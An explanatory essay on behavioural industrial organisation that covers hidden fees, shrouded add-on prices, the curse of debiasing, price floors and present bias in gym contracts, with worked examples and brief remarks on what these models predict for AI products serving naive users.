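# How firms exploit naive consumers, and what that predicts for AI systems serving naive users

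## How a firm can profit from a buyer's mistake

Behavioural industrial organisation is the branch of economics that studies how firms set prices and design products when some customers make predictable mistakes. Economists developed it by studying markets such as bank accounts, phone plans and loans. It also applies to AI systems, because people who use a chatbot, companion app or shopping assistant may misjudge its quality, its cost or how much they will use it. A rival might then win the customer by explaining the mistake, or the seller might keep quiet and profit from it. Which happens depends on a few conditions, most of which economists identified before chatbot subscriptions existed.

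Economists call a consumer naive if they hold a systematically wrong belief about a price, a product or their own future behaviour. A sophisticated consumer correctly anticipates the same charges, flaws or lapses and acts on that. The terms don't refer to intelligence, and one person can be sophisticated about a mortgage and naive about a phone plan. A firm can plan a charge around a systematic error because many of its customers make it in the same direction.

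### The headline price and the hidden price

*Behavioral Industrial Organization* (Heidhues and Kőszegi, 2018), a survey of the field, fits many earlier models into one simple framework. Two firms sell competing versions of a product, and each unit costs them c to supply. Each firm sets a headline price f, which buyers see and compare, and a hidden price a, which naive buyers overlook when choosing. (The survey's terms are "anticipated" and "additional" price.) A naive buyer therefore chooses as if the price were f but pays f + a.

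Misunderstanding the contract is one of three kinds of buyer mistake that can create a hidden price. Some bank customers choose an account as if it had no overdraft charges, and many investors do not fully understand their mutual funds' management fees, even though the law requires the funds to disclose them.

Buyers may also understand a contract perfectly but mispredict how much they will use the service. Mobile-phone customers, for example, tend to estimate their average monthly calling time correctly but underestimate how much it varies from month to month. Suppose a plan includes 100 minutes a month and charges for every minute beyond that. A customer who expects to use 100 minutes every month expects no extra charge. If she instead alternates between 50 and 150 minutes, her average is still 100, but she pays for 50 extra minutes every other month.

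The last kind of mistake concerns a statistical fact about the world. In a model by the economist Ran Spiegler, patients choose among healers whose treatments do nothing. Some patients recover anyway, and each patient judges a healer by a single case. A patient who happens to hear of a recovery concludes that the treatment works and will pay for it.

A buyer can also know the full price of a product but overestimate its value. Someone who thinks a product is worth $150 to her when it is worth $120 overestimates her gain by $30, just as if she had missed a $30 charge. Heidhues and Kőszegi treat the two errors alike for most purposes, but when the buyer overestimates value, the firm's extra profit comes from spending less on quality or selling more units. Film studios seem to have profited in this way. Films that they withheld from critics earned more at the American box office than reviewed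 films of similar quality and tended to disappoint their audiences, though it is hard to rule out other differences between the two groups. Companies selling AI products may profit in a similar way. According to *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026), some companies have used the hype around AI to exaggerate what their products can do, and sellers compete less hard when buyers cannot judge quality.

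All of these models make the questionable assumption that naive buyers never look at a very cheap offer and wonder how the firm makes its money. Heidhues and Kőszegi admit that there is little evidence for this. They defend it as a starting point, arguing that people who miss basic features of a product are unlikely to reason carefully about the seller's motives.

### When competition gives the money back

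In the simplest version of the model, a hidden price does not always hurt the people who pay it.

Suppose the product costs $100 to supply and is worth $150 to every buyer. Buyers differ in which firm's version they prefer, and t, here $10, measures how strong those preferences are. If one firm charges a visible price f and its rival charges f′, the first firm sells to a share ½ + (f′ − f)/(2t) of the buyers. This share doesn't depend on the hidden price a, because buyers ignore it. A firm that raises its hidden price therefore loses no customers, so both firms raise it as far as they can, say to $30.

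Each customer now brings in f + a − c, and this margin equals t when both firms choose their best headline price. If everyone understood the charges, the total price would be $110. A hidden price of $30 makes each customer worth $30 more, so the firms compete for customers by cutting the headline price to $80. The naive buyer still pays $80 + $30 = $110.

| Market | Headline price | Hidden price | Total paid | Buyer's gain |
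|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two rivals, buyers understand | $110 | $0 | $110 | $40 |
| Two rivals, naive buyers | $80 | $30 | $110 | $40 |
| No effective rival, buyers understand | $150 | $0 | $150 | $0 |
| No effective rival, naive buyers | $150 | $30 | $180 | −$30 |

Heidhues and Kőszegi call this the "safety-in-markets" benchmark. The last two rows show how much it depends on competition. A seller without effective rivals charges a headline price equal to the product's full value and collects the hidden price as well. Naive buyers therefore have more to gain from competition than sophisticated ones. If perfect competition replaced the monopoly and brought the total price down to $100, a sophisticated buyer would gain $50 and a naive buyer $80.

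There is some evidence that the two prices behave differently. Portuguese driving schools charge a basic fee for lessons up to the first exam and a further fee to students who have to retake it. Katja Seim and colleagues found that the basic fee falls as the number of competing schools rises, but the retake fee does not. In a survey, a significant fraction of students did not know about the retake fee, and those students were also more likely to overestimate their chance of passing.

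Buyers in the benchmark never learn of their mistake, although in this special case it costs them nothing. An honest firm that charged $110 with no hidden price would look $30 more expensive than its rival and, by the formula above, would sell to no one. If it explained the hidden charge to everybody, buyers would discover that both firms cost $110, and the honest firm would gain nothing. Heidhues and Kőszegi cite a result by Gottlieb and Smetters that the same outcome can persist even when all but one of the competing firms want only to help their customers and break even.

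### What breaks the benchmark

Even when firms compete, they often keep part of their fee revenue instead of returning it all to buyers through a lower headline price. They may face a price floor, a level (often zero) below which they cannot usefully cut the headline price. Buyers may not compare offers, so a lower headline price wins few customers. Or buyers may underweight the whole price, as when they forget a tax added at the till, and so respond weakly to any discount. Grubb (2015), in *Behavioral Consumers in Industrial Organization*, describes this using the pass-through rate, the fraction of a small change in cost that reaches customers in the price. Competition returns all the fee revenue if the rate is one, but if it is lower, naive buyers pay more in total than they would if they understood the fees.

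When a firm uses revenue from a hidden charge to lower its headline price, the lower price also benefits sophisticated buyers who avoid the charge. Naive buyers therefore get back less than they paid in hidden charges, and the rest is a cross-subsidy to sophisticated buyers.

Even when competition returns the whole hidden charge to buyers through a lower headline price, people can still buy things they should not buy. Suppose a product costs $100 to supply and is worth $90 to buyers. If firms charge a hidden price of $30, perfect competition lowers the headline price to $70. Buyers expect to gain $20 but lose $10.

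Finally, firms may distort the product itself to collect more money. High roaming fees bring in money from travellers who did not think about them when they signed up, but also make people call less while abroad. Stronger competition does little to fix this. In Heidhues and Kőszegi's basic cases, it lowers the headline price but leaves the hidden price and the resulting waste unchanged. Competition can even make things worse. In Gamp and Krähmer's model, naive buyers believe that every firm sells high quality. As searching becomes easier, competition reduces the profit on good products, and bad ones take over the market.

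### Present bias, and not knowing about it

Of the three mistakes, mispredicting one's own behaviour has the most developed theory, and much of it rests on present bias. This is the tendency to give extra weight to costs and benefits that arrive now, so that later choices depart from earlier plans. Kőszegi (2014), in *Behavioral Contract Theory*, gives the standard formula. At time t, a person values a stream of good and bad experiences u as

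u<sub>t</sub> + βδu<sub>t+1</sub> + βδ²u<sub>t+2</sub> + βδ³u<sub>t+3</sub> + …

Here δ is ordinary patience, and β (beta) is an extra discount factor applied equally to everything in the future. If β is 1, there is no present bias. β̂ (beta-hat) is what the person believes their β will be later. Someone whose β̂ equals β is fully sophisticated, and someone who has present bias but a β̂ of 1 is fully naive. Most people are probably somewhere in between, a case O'Donoghue and Rabin modelled in *Choice and Procrastination*.

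Suppose a form takes 60 minutes to fill in on Thursday, or 75 minutes if you leave it until the deadline on Friday. Let β be 0.75, β̂ be 0.85 and δ be 1. On Monday both days are in the future, so β discounts them equally and you plan to do the form on Thursday. When Thursday comes, the 60 minutes are immediate, while Friday's 75 feel like 0.75 × 75, or about 56, so you wait. On Monday you didn't expect to wait, because you thought Friday's work would feel like 0.85 × 75, or about 64 minutes, which is more than 60. A small fee for filing on Friday would therefore have seemed on Monday to cost you nothing, but you would have ended up paying it.

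Those values are close to experimental estimates. In *Estimating present bias and sophistication over effort and money* (Cerrone, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026), participants chose online how many transcription tasks to do on the same day and on later days, and predicted their later choices. They chose 14% fewer tasks for the same day than for a future day, and predicted that they would choose 10% fewer. This puts β between 0.70 and 0.79 and β̂ between 0.80 and 0.88. The average present bias over money was close to zero.

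How much people know about their own bias is less settled. Participants in Cerrone and colleagues' experiment foresaw about three quarters of the gap. *An Experiment on Time Preference and Misprediction in Unpleasant Tasks*, which followed 100 participants over seven weeks, reports a β of 0.83 and finds that participants were aware of only 9 to 18% of their bias. Both experiments found some naivete, which is what matters to a firm.

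Most of the harm in these markets comes from the buyer's false belief. O'Donoghue and Rabin (1999), in *Doing It Now or Later*, showed that when the cost of a task is immediate, a small present bias can severely harm people only if they are naive. In Kőszegi's example of a competitive loan market, sophisticated borrowers get the contract that is best for them, while even slightly naive borrowers sign one that costs them twice what they expected. These results don't require the present-bias formula to be literally true. O'Donoghue and Rabin (2015), in *Present Bias*, say the model is clearly not "correct" but defend it as useful and disciplined.

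### Four questions to ask of any market

The information that would help buyers depends on what they misjudge. Bar-Gill and Ferrari, two legal scholars, point out that American and European disclosure rules deal almost entirely with the features of the product. Those disclosures do little for a buyer who understands the terms but misjudges her own behavior. She would learn more from the average amount that customers pay in late fees, and more still from her own record of late fees.

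Hidden prices differ in whether an informed user can avoid them and what it takes to do so. Credit-card holders can avoid interest by paying the balance each month. Naive and sophisticated cardholders both expect to do this and often choose the same cards, and the sophisticated ones benefit when the naive ones fail to pay in full. Investors in a managed mutual fund can't avoid its management fee, so informed investors tend to put their money elsewhere.

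In the benchmark, a rival would not gain by explaining the mistake. In other markets an explanation can be profitable, for instance if it lets the firm cut some waste and keep the savings. But if the product is bad, customers who understand it may stop buying, in which case no seller has a reason to explain it. Economists call it shrouding when firms hide an attribute that they could reveal at almost no cost.

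Consumers do learn from their mistakes on their own, but slowly and unevenly. *Learning in the Credit Card Market* (Agarwal, Driscoll and colleagues, 2013) followed four million monthly card statements and found that fee payments fall by 75% over the first four years of an account. However, cardholders forgot roughly 10% or more of what they had learned each month, and those with lower incomes learned half as fast as those with higher incomes. *Are High-Interest Loans Predatory?* (Allcott, Kim and colleagues, 2022) found that only the least experienced quarter of payday borrowers underestimate how likely they are to borrow again. In a laboratory task, *Learning About One's Self* (Le Yaouanq and Schwardmann, 2022) found that people draw unbiased lessons from their own past behaviour, which would in time remove their naivete.

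Firms also influence how much their customers learn. In *The Depth and Reach of Exploitation*, Balzer and Young (2026) assume that people will work out their mistake only if it costs them enough money to justify the effort. The depth of exploitation is how much each naive buyer loses, and its reach is how many buyers stay naive. A monopolist has to trade depth against reach. If a $5 loss leaves 90% of customers naive and a $20 loss leaves only 20% naive, the firm earns an average of $4.50 per customer from the small loss and $4 from the large one, so it prefers the small one. This fits the observation that people keep paying for cheap subscriptions they no longer value.

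Competing firms cannot hold back in the same way. If a firm offered naive buyers a milder contract, the offer would look worse to them and they would go to a rival. Competition can therefore deepen exploitation, which leads more people to make the effort to protect themselves. In Balzer and Young's model, both effects occur whenever competition leaves consumers worse off overall, so a regulator who sees fewer people caught by a charge cannot conclude that the charge has become milder.

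## Hotel rooms and printer ink: hidden charges that competition leaves in place

In the early 2000s, an inkjet printer's patented cartridges cost about ten times as much as the printer over the life of the machine, and only 3% of owners claimed to have known the cost of printing when they bought their printer. Hewlett-Packard's website gave this cost, but visitors had to click through more links to find it than to find any other fact about the printer. Gabaix and Laibson, in *Shrouded Attributes, Consumer Myopia, and Information Suppression in Competitive Markets* (2006), collected these facts and asked why rival manufacturers did not win customers by exposing the cost.

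Many economists expected competition to remove hidden charges. Carl Shapiro argued in 1995 that a manufacturer could raise the price of its machine towards cost, lower the price of its supplies towards cost, and tell buyers that its total price was no higher than anyone else's. Overpriced supplies lead people to print less than they would like or to go to some trouble to avoid printing, and a firm that removed this waste could share the saving with its customers. A buyer who reasons correctly also assumes that a price she cannot see is high. Any firm with a moderate price would therefore want to reveal it, and only the worst offers would stay hidden.

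In Gabaix and Laibson's model, an honest firm fails even though there is waste it could remove. This answers Shapiro in a way the benchmark case cannot, because that case, in which competition returns the whole hidden price to buyers, has no waste to remove.

### The honest hotel that attracts nobody

Suppose a hotel room costs $100 to supply. Guests also spend $20 on parking, phone calls and room service, which nobody thinks about when booking. For simplicity, assume these extras cost the hotel nothing. Competition pushes the hotel, which Gabaix and Laibson call Hilton, to charge $80 for the room, since $80 plus $20 just covers its costs.

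A rival chain called Transparent now offers rooms at $100 with free extras, and advertises that Hilton's extras are expensive. Assume that the advertising is free and that every traveller sees and understands it. A traveller who knows about the extras can plan around them, for instance by bringing a mobile phone or taking taxis instead of renting a car that she would have to park. If she would pay $10 to avoid this inconvenience, a night at Hilton is equivalent to paying $80 + $10 = $90. Transparent charges $100, so she books at Hilton.

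Transparent's campaign has saved each of Hilton's guests $10 and cost Hilton $20 of revenue per guest, but it has brought Transparent no bookings. Gabaix and Laibson call this the "curse of debiasing". Debiasing means teaching naive buyers about the hidden price so that they behave like sophisticated ones. The curse is that this makes them less profitable for every firm, including the one that taught them. Hilton loses $20 on a guest who pays $80 and buys no extras. It would like to turn her away, but it can't distinguish her from other guests when she books.

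The same thing happens in other markets. An informed bank customer collects the $50 gift for opening an account and avoids some of the fees that pay for it. A fund manager who explained that stock picking does not work would send investors to index funds, where there is little profit to make. At the time, Chase offered credit cards that charged no interest on debt transferred from another card, but it applied repayments to that debt first, so new purchases kept accumulating interest. A sophisticated customer could avoid that interest by transferring a balance and never buying anything with the card.

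### How many naive customers it takes

If every guest brought their own phone, Hilton could not afford to sell rooms at $80. Hiding the extras is therefore profitable only if enough guests are naive, and the formal model shows how many.

The model has three steps. First, each firm sets its headline price f and its hidden price a, and decides whether to reveal a, which it can do for free. Customers then choose a firm. Sophisticated customers cannot see a shrouded price, but they guess it correctly. Naive customers consider it only if a firm reveals it and they notice. Anyone who expects the charge can avoid it at this step by paying a cost e. In the last step, everyone discovers the charge, and those who did not avoid it in advance pay it. The hidden price has a ceiling, p̄ ("p-bar"), because a higher charge would lead customers to complain, cancel or find a last-minute way out, or would bring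 legal intervention. Avoiding the charge in advance costs less than paying the maximum, so e is less than p̄.

Let α be the share of naive customers, c the cost of the basic product and t the profit per customer that firms earn because buyers differ in their tastes. Gabaix and Laibson's Proposition 1 describes two possible equilibria, meaning sets of choices from which no firm gains by departing alone:

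- If α is greater than e/p̄, there is an equilibrium in which firms hide the add-on price and set f = c − αp̄ + t and a = p̄.
- If α is less than e/p̄, there is an equilibrium in which firms reveal it and set f = c − e + t and a = e.

A firm can charge the full p̄ and sell the add-on only to naive customers, which earns αp̄ per customer on average. Or it can charge e, the most an informed customer will pay rather than make other arrangements, and sell the add-on to everyone. Hiding the add-on's price is more profitable when αp̄ is more than e. In the hotel example, e is $10 and p̄ is $20, so the cutoff is a naive share of 50%.

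In the lecture slides *Shrouded Attributes*, Sarver (2024) works through both sides of the cutoff under perfect competition (t = 0). When 75% of guests are naive, the room rate is $85. Naive guests pay $105 in total, while informed guests bear $95, including the inconvenience of avoiding the extras. A hotel that explained the extras could charge informed guests at most $95 for the room and extras together, which is below its cost.

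With 25% naive guests, hotels that hid their extras would break even at a room rate of $95. But one of them could then profit by revealing the extras and charging $9 for them while keeping the $95 rate. Informed guests would rather pay $9 for the extras than go to $10 of trouble to avoid them, so the hotel would take in $104 for a room that costs it $100 to provide. Competition would then bring the prices to $90 for the room and $10 for the extras, and every guest would pay $100.

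The cutoff does not depend on the number of competitors or the size of t. Whether the shrouded equilibrium survives also does not depend on how many naive customers an explanation reaches. But if it reaches enough people, an equilibrium in which every hotel reveals its extras can exist as well, even when the naive share is above 50%. The model shows that hidden charges can survive competition and free advertising, but not how a market gets into that state.

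In the shrouded equilibrium, each sophisticated customer spends e to avoid something that costs the firm nothing to provide, so the waste averages (1 − α)e per customer. With 75% naive guests, that is $2.50. The transfer between the groups is larger, because a sophisticated customer ends up p̄ − e better off than a naive one, or $10 a night in this example.

Printer owners can adjust how much they print, so Gabaix and Laibson also give a version of the condition for add-ons that people buy in varying amounts. They divide the cross-subsidy that sophisticated customers receive by the social surplus lost because the add-on's high price changes those customers' choices. Firms can keep the price hidden if this ratio is above one. In the hotel example, the ratio is αp̄/e, or 1.5 when three quarters of the guests are naive. Each charge on a product has its own ratio, so a firm may advertise one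 charge and hide another. Charges are most likely to stay hidden when they are easy to avoid and large for customers who don't avoid them.

### Teaching some of the customers

Since firms won't educate naive customers, a government or a consumer organisation might. An example from Kőszegi's *Behavioral Contract Theory* shows how this can backfire. His figures fit a product that costs $50 to supply, with a hidden charge of $50 that an informed buyer can avoid at a cost of $10. If everyone is naive, competition drives the headline price to zero and each buyer pays $50. If half the buyers learn about the charge, the headline price rises to $25. The naive half now pay $75, and the informed half bear $35. Applying the same formulas to smaller naive shares completes the picture:

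| Naive share | Headline price | Hidden price | Naive buyer pays | Informed buyer bears | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $0 | $50 | $50 | – | $50.00 |
| 50% | $25 | $50 | $75 | $35 | $55.00 |
| 25% | $37.50 | $50 | $87.50 | $47.50 | $57.50 |
| 10% | $40 | $10 | $50 | $50 | $50.00 |

A buyer who learns to avoid the hidden charge gains, but firms lose some of the revenue that kept the headline price low, and one more person spends $10 on avoidance. The remaining naive buyers and those who already knew about the charge are both worse off. Firms cut the hidden price only when the naive share falls below 20%, the cutoff for these numbers, and then the harm disappears all at once. *Add-on Pricing, Naive Consumers, and the Hidden Welfare Costs of Education* (2011) reaches a similar conclusion in a model where firms can also partially reveal their add-on prices, finding that education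 lowers welfare if it is too weak to change what firms do.

The pattern also makes reform unpopular. Kőszegi points out, in a remark Sarver passes on to students, that the market moves money from naive to sophisticated buyers, and that nobody believes they are naive. Everyone therefore expects to gain from the transfer.

Gabaix and Laibson were doubtful about disclosure rules. A government could require printer makers to display the cost of ink per page, which covers most of what a buyer needs to know, but no single figure can summarize the fees for the thousands of services that come with a bank account. They mention that Singapore limited hotels' surcharge on an international call to 30 Singapore cents, but they were also wary of caps because they worried that price controls have unintended effects. In their model, however, caps have a clear advantage over partial education, because lowering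 the maximum add-on price, p̄, reduces the charge for everyone who is still naive.

### Why hidden fees come and go

Customers who pay a surprise charge often remember it. Gabaix and Laibson extend their model to customers who face the same charge repeatedly and stop paying once they understand it. Suppose each hotel guest faces the charge ten times. If a naive guest pays eight times before learning, the naive share needed to guarantee a shrouded equilibrium rises from 50% to 62.5%. If she learns after five payments, the required share rises to 100%, and a shrouded equilibrium is no longer guaranteed.

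This suggests that an individual fee has a life cycle. When the fee is new, few customers know about it, and firms hide it and price it well above cost. As customers learn about it, the fee falls and firms stop hiding it. Gabaix and Laibson believe this but do not test it. Agarwal and colleagues found that credit-card fees decline steeply over the first years of an account, which fits the claim that customers learn.

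When one fee declines, customers may not stay better off for long. New customers arrive who have never paid it, and older ones forget, particularly when the amounts are small. But Gabaix and Laibson think the main reason is that firms invent new charges. When they wrote, banks had only recently begun to emphasize income from fees. In a market where products change rapidly, customers would therefore have little time to use what they had learned.

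### Could the customers simply be rational?

*A Model of Add-on Pricing* (Ellison 2003, final version 2005) showed that high add-on prices can arise even when buyers forecast every charge correctly, so such prices do not prove that anyone is naive. In the model, some customers care less about money and will pay for extras, while others, whom Ellison calls "cheapskates", buy only the basic product. Firms advertise the basic price and reveal the price of the extras once the customer has come to the shop.

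If the two groups are similar, with a dollar mattering at most 1.6 times as much to one as to the other, everyone buys the extras and pays the same total as if firms had advertised all their prices. Ellison compares this to a market where everyone knows that every shop charges exactly $17 more than it announces.

If the groups differ more, firms sell extras only to the customers who care less about money, and their profits go up. A car-rental company, for example, might lose $5 on a customer who only rents the car but make $25 on one who also buys insurance. Cutting the advertised rate would attract mostly bargain hunters, on whom the company loses money, so it has less reason to cut. None of this requires naive customers. The company uses the high price of insurance to charge more to people who are willing to pay more, which economists call price discrimination.

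Ellison's account explains high add-on prices better than it explains why firms hide them. In the simplest extension of his model, where firms choose what to advertise, a firm does better if it stops hiding them, so he needs further assumptions to explain why the practice continues. Gabaix and Laibson argue that if buyers are rational and disclosure is nearly free, a firm gains nothing from hiding its ink costs behind a chain of links, since buyers will assume those costs are high. Heidhues and Kőszegi treat a firm's strict preference for hiding a price as indirect evidence that some of its customers are naive.

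What customers do after paying a fee is a sharper test of whether they knew about it. If people pay overdraft fees because they value the service, a customer who has just paid one will probably pay another. If they pay because they didn't know about the fee, having just paid one makes them less likely to pay again. Gabaix and Laibson cite bank data that show the second pattern. The survey of printer owners is weaker evidence than it looks, because rational buyers in Ellison's model also don't know the exact price of the extras when they choose a shop. They do guess it correctly on average, so a better survey would ask buyers to estimate their ink costs and check whether most of them guess too low, as Gabaix and Laibson propose.

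### What happened in online auctions

Online auctions allow a direct test of whether buyers overlook part of a price. A seller sets an opening bid and a separate shipping charge, and an attentive bidder should care only about the sum. Hossain and Morgan, in *A Test of the Revenue Equivalence Theorem using Field Experiments on eBay*, ran 80 auctions, half for music CDs and half for Xbox games. They set the minimum total at $4 or $8 and varied how much of it was shipping. A $4 minimum could be a $4 opening bid with free shipping, or a bid of a few cents with nearly $4 of shipping. At $4, the auctions with low opening bids and high shipping charges earned more. At $8, this held for the games but not for the CDs, where $8 was more than half the retail price.

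That experiment could not show whether bidders missed the shipping charge or saw it and treated it differently from the bid. Brown, Hossain and Morgan (2010), in *Shrouded Attributes and Information Suppression*, therefore varied both the size of the charge and how openly the seller disclosed it. Raising a hidden charge increased the seller's revenue, as did disclosing a low one. Changes in the number of bidders did not explain either result.

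Hossain and Morgan (2006), in an earlier working paper with the same main title, found that the gain from moving part of the price into shipping vanished when they stated the charge explicitly and when eBay began to display shipping fees prominently. Sellers' average revenue seems to have risen after eBay's change. So hiding a charge can benefit one seller even where sellers as a group would earn more if the site displayed everyone's charges.

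How much buyers overlook seems to depend on how much is at stake. According to *Do bidders compensate for shipping fees in online auctions?*, bidders for computer monitors, which are expensive to ship, lowered their bids by almost the whole fee, so each extra dollar of shipping left the seller only 5 cents better off. Sellers of coins, which are cheap to ship, appear to have kept the entire dollar. This difference agrees with Balzer and Young's assumption that larger losses get more attention. Experienced bidders for monitors also adjusted more fully than inexperienced ones.

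These studies support one part of Gabaix and Laibson's theory, that some buyers ignore a price they cannot easily see. Hossain (2026), in *Price Transparency*, a presentation to a US Federal Trade Commission conference, still summarises the research this way. The studies do not test the curse of debiasing, because a winning bidder cannot avoid the shipping fee by planning ahead. A bidder who learns about the fee therefore has no reason to prefer the seller who hid it.

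### When the price cannot fall any further

In the hotel example, firms don't get rich by exploiting naive guests, because they pass the money on through lower room rates. They can do this because a rate of $80 can easily be cut further. *Inferior Products and Profitable Deception* (Heidhues, Kőszegi and Murooka, 2017) studies markets in which a price floor rules out further discounts.

The price floor may come from the law. The US Investment Company Act of 1940 stops mutual funds from diluting existing investors' shares to favour new ones, so a fund cannot pay people to join. It may also come from how customers behave. If a firm offered $15 to everyone who signed up, people with no interest in using the product would sign up just for the money. For many products, then, the floor is about zero, and many AI products are already priced there.

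Suppose several firms offer the same app. It costs $10 a year per user to supply and is worth $14 a year to each user. Each firm can also collect up to $25 a year from each user in charges that users overlook and cannot avoid. Without a floor on the headline price, competition would push it down to minus $15. With a floor at zero, every firm gives the app away and makes $25 − $10 = $15 a year on each user. Users think they are getting $14 of value for free, but they pay $25 in hidden charges and so lose $11 a year.

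To win the whole market by explaining the charges, a firm would have to cut its total price from $25 to $14, because users who understood the charges would leave if the total were higher. That would leave a profit of $4 per user. With three equal firms, hiding the charges earns each of them a third of the $15 profit, or $5 for every user in the market, so none of them explains. With four firms, hiding earns each of them $3.75. One of them then prefers to explain, and competition brings the total price down to the cost of $10.

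In general, a firm with market share s keeps quiet if

s(f<sub>min</sub> + p̄ − c) ≥ v − c

where f<sub>min</sub> is the floor, v is what the product is worth to users, and users who buy nothing gain nothing. The left side is the firm's share of the profits from hiding, and the right side is the most it can earn by explaining.

If the app is worth $9 instead of $14, the right side is negative, because informed users will not pay enough to cover the $10 cost. No firm gains by explaining the hidden charges, however many firms compete. Entry by new firms can therefore end hidden charges when a product is worth more than it costs to provide, but not when it is worth less. Heidhues and colleagues infer that if many firms have entered an industry and still hide their charges, the product is probably worth less than it costs.

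A better alternative can leave naive users worse off. In the earlier example, where four firms sell an app worth $14, a firm gains by explaining the hidden charges. That changes if firms also sell a different app that is worth $14 but costs only $8 to supply, at a price of $8 with no hidden charges. Sophisticated users buy it and gain $6. Naive users compare a price of $8 with a price of zero and choose the app with the hidden charges. If a firm explained those charges, its users would switch to the $8 app unless it charged $8 or less for something that costs it $10. With the better app on the market, all four firms can therefore keep the charges hidden, and naive users lose $11 a year.

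Even a firm that mainly sells the better app may have no reason to explain the hidden charges, since competition has reduced its profit on that app to nothing. It needs some advantage over its rivals. If it can supply the better app for $7 while rivals need $8, it earns $1 on each user it wins over. It will then explain the hidden charges if it receives almost none of the profit from them. But if it also serves a tenth of the naive users, it already earns $1.50 for every naive user in the market, which is more than the $1 it would gain by explaining, so it stays silent. Heidhues and colleagues cite Vanguard, which specialises in low-fee index funds, as a firm that does some educating. They expect such efforts to stay small when explaining is costly and the firm's advantage is slight.

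A firm may also want to explain hidden charges to customers because its rival is better at collecting them. Suppose a room costs one hotel $95 to supply and another $100, and the first can collect $10 in unavoidable extras while the second can collect $20. If both hide their extras, the less efficient hotel can undercut its rival, because it breaks even at a room rate of $80 and the rival at $85. Once guests understand the extras, they compare total prices, and the efficient hotel can win them by charging just under $100 in total. This example doesn't depend on a price floor, and in Heidhues and colleagues' account, hotels and printers may not have a binding one.

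Whether firms inform buyers also depends on what the buyers have overlooked. Telling them about an unnoticed extra that is worth its price to them makes the product more attractive, so some firm will do it. But if buyers overestimate what the product is worth, an explanation drives them away, which gives firms more reason to stay silent.

The profit margin on a bad product gives firms a reason to promote it. They may pay advisers commissions to recommend it, advertise it heavily, or add features that make it look better. The superior product gets no such help because it earns them nothing extra. Heidhues and colleagues advise regulators to concentrate on industries with a binding price floor, and suggest identifying them by their unusually high profits. But regulators would have to measure profit per customer before marketing costs, because firms may spend the whole margin on finding more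 naive buyers.

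## Gym memberships and forgotten subscriptions: contracts for people who misjudge themselves

A new gym member who reads her contract knows what the gym will charge. She can still overpay if she goes less often than she planned or keeps paying after she stops going. Her mistake is about her own behavior, unlike that of hotel guests and printer owners, who overlook a price.

In *Contract Design and Self-Control* (2004), the economists Stefano DellaVigna and Ulrike Malmendier worked out which contract earns a firm the most from customers who misjudge themselves. Two years later they published a study of which contracts real gym members signed and how often those members went to the gym.

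### Why a gym might charge nothing per visit

The model has three dates. On the first, the gym offers a contract with a lump-sum fee L and a price p per visit, and the customer accepts or refuses. On the second, if she accepted, she pays L, finds out how much effort a visit would take that day, and decides whether to go. If she goes, she pays p and makes the effort, which is equivalent to losing x dollars. She receives the benefit b, such as better health, only on the third date.

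Present bias, the extra weight people give to whatever happens now, leads her to three different answers about when a visit is worthwhile:

- When she signs, she would like to go whenever x ≤ δb − p.
- She expects that she will go whenever x ≤ β̂δb − p.
- On the day, she actually goes whenever x ≤ βδb − p.

Suppose a gym member has ten possible gym days in a month. Visits are free, and each brings a benefit worth $20 but takes effort equivalent to between $0 and $20, with every amount equally likely. Let δ = 1, β = 0.75 and β̂ = 0.85. When she signs up, she wants to go on all ten days. On average, she expects to go 8.5 times but actually goes 7.5 times.

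The gym sets L at the most she is willing to pay and then looks for the most profitable p. Let k be the gym's cost per visit, G(y) the probability that the effort is at most y, and g the density of that distribution. The best price is

p = k − (1 − β̂)δb · g(β̂δb − p)/g(βδb − p) − [G(β̂δb − p) − G(βδb − p)]/g(βδb − p)

The price per visit is therefore below cost, for two reasons. The first is that some customers want help committing to go. A customer who knows she will skip visits she would like to make will accept a higher membership fee in exchange for a lower price per visit, because the lower price will get her to go. This part of the discount is zero for a fully naive customer, who sees no need for help.

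The second subtraction arises because the customer overestimates how often she will go. If the gym cuts the per-visit price p by $1, it can raise the membership fee L by $1 for every visit she expects to make, but it gives up $1 only on the visits she does make. This subtraction is zero for a customer who predicts her visits correctly.

In the example, commitment takes $3 off the price and overestimated use takes off another $2. If a visit costs the gym $5, the best price per visit is exactly zero. The same holds for customers who know more or less about themselves, because the two parts always add up to $5 when effort is spread evenly:

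| Customer | Visits expected | Visits made | Monthly fee | Value of visits, less effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated (β̂ = 0.75) | 7.5 | 7.5 | $93.75 | $93.75 |
| Partly naive (β̂ = 0.85) | 8.5 | 7.5 | $97.75 | $93.75 |
| Fully naive (β̂ = 1) | 10 | 7.5 | $100.00 | $93.75 |

A flat fee therefore doesn't prove that a gym's members are naive. The sophisticated member gets what she pays for, while the fully naive one overpays by $6.25 a month. The table shows the fees a gym without rivals would charge. Competition would push them down towards the gym's costs, $37.50 for 7.5 visits, but would leave the price per visit at zero.

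The opposite holds for goods that people enjoy now but whose downsides come later. A naive gambler plays more than he expected to, so the firm does best with a low entry fee L and a price per use p above cost. If it raises p by $1, it must cut L by $1 for each use he expects, but it collects an extra $1 for each use he makes. A sophisticated gambler may also prefer the high price, because it restrains him. DellaVigna and Malmendier connect this to Las Vegas hotels, which sold rooms and meals cheaply and made their money at the tables. Among AI products, companion apps are the most likely to fit this case.

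### What gym members paid for each visit

*Paying Not to Go to the Gym* (DellaVigna and Malmendier, 2006) followed 7,752 members of three New England health clubs for about three years. The clubs recorded every visit by card swipe and had reason to be careful, because local employers who subsidised memberships received attendance reports.

Two of the clubs charged $70 to $85 a month for a contract that renewed automatically until the member cancelled. A one-year contract cost ten times the monthly fee and expired at the end of the year. Anyone could also pay $12 per visit or buy ten visits for $100. These options were typical. Of 97 clubs that the two economists surveyed around Boston, 87 offered a monthly contract and 90 an annual one, and neither type had a per-visit fee.

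Most members had some subsidy, so the cleanest comparison uses the 866 people who chose the monthly contract and paid for it themselves. In their first six months, they paid an average of $75 a month and went 4.4 times a month, or $17.27 per visit. The ten-visit pass would have cost them $10 per visit. Four out of five would have saved money by paying per visit. Over a whole membership, the average loss was $614, out of $1,423 paid to the club.

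These members may have bought the flat fee as a commitment, like the sophisticated customer in the table. That would explain why they paid more than $10 a visit, but not why people overestimate how often they will go. DellaVigna and Malmendier asked 48 people at a California shopping mall about their gym plans for the next month. On average they forecast 9.5 visits, while members of the New England clubs actually averaged 4.2. At 9.5 visits, passes would cost $95 and the monthly contract would be cheaper. When the same people imagined going five times a month, 30 of the 48 preferred the pass.

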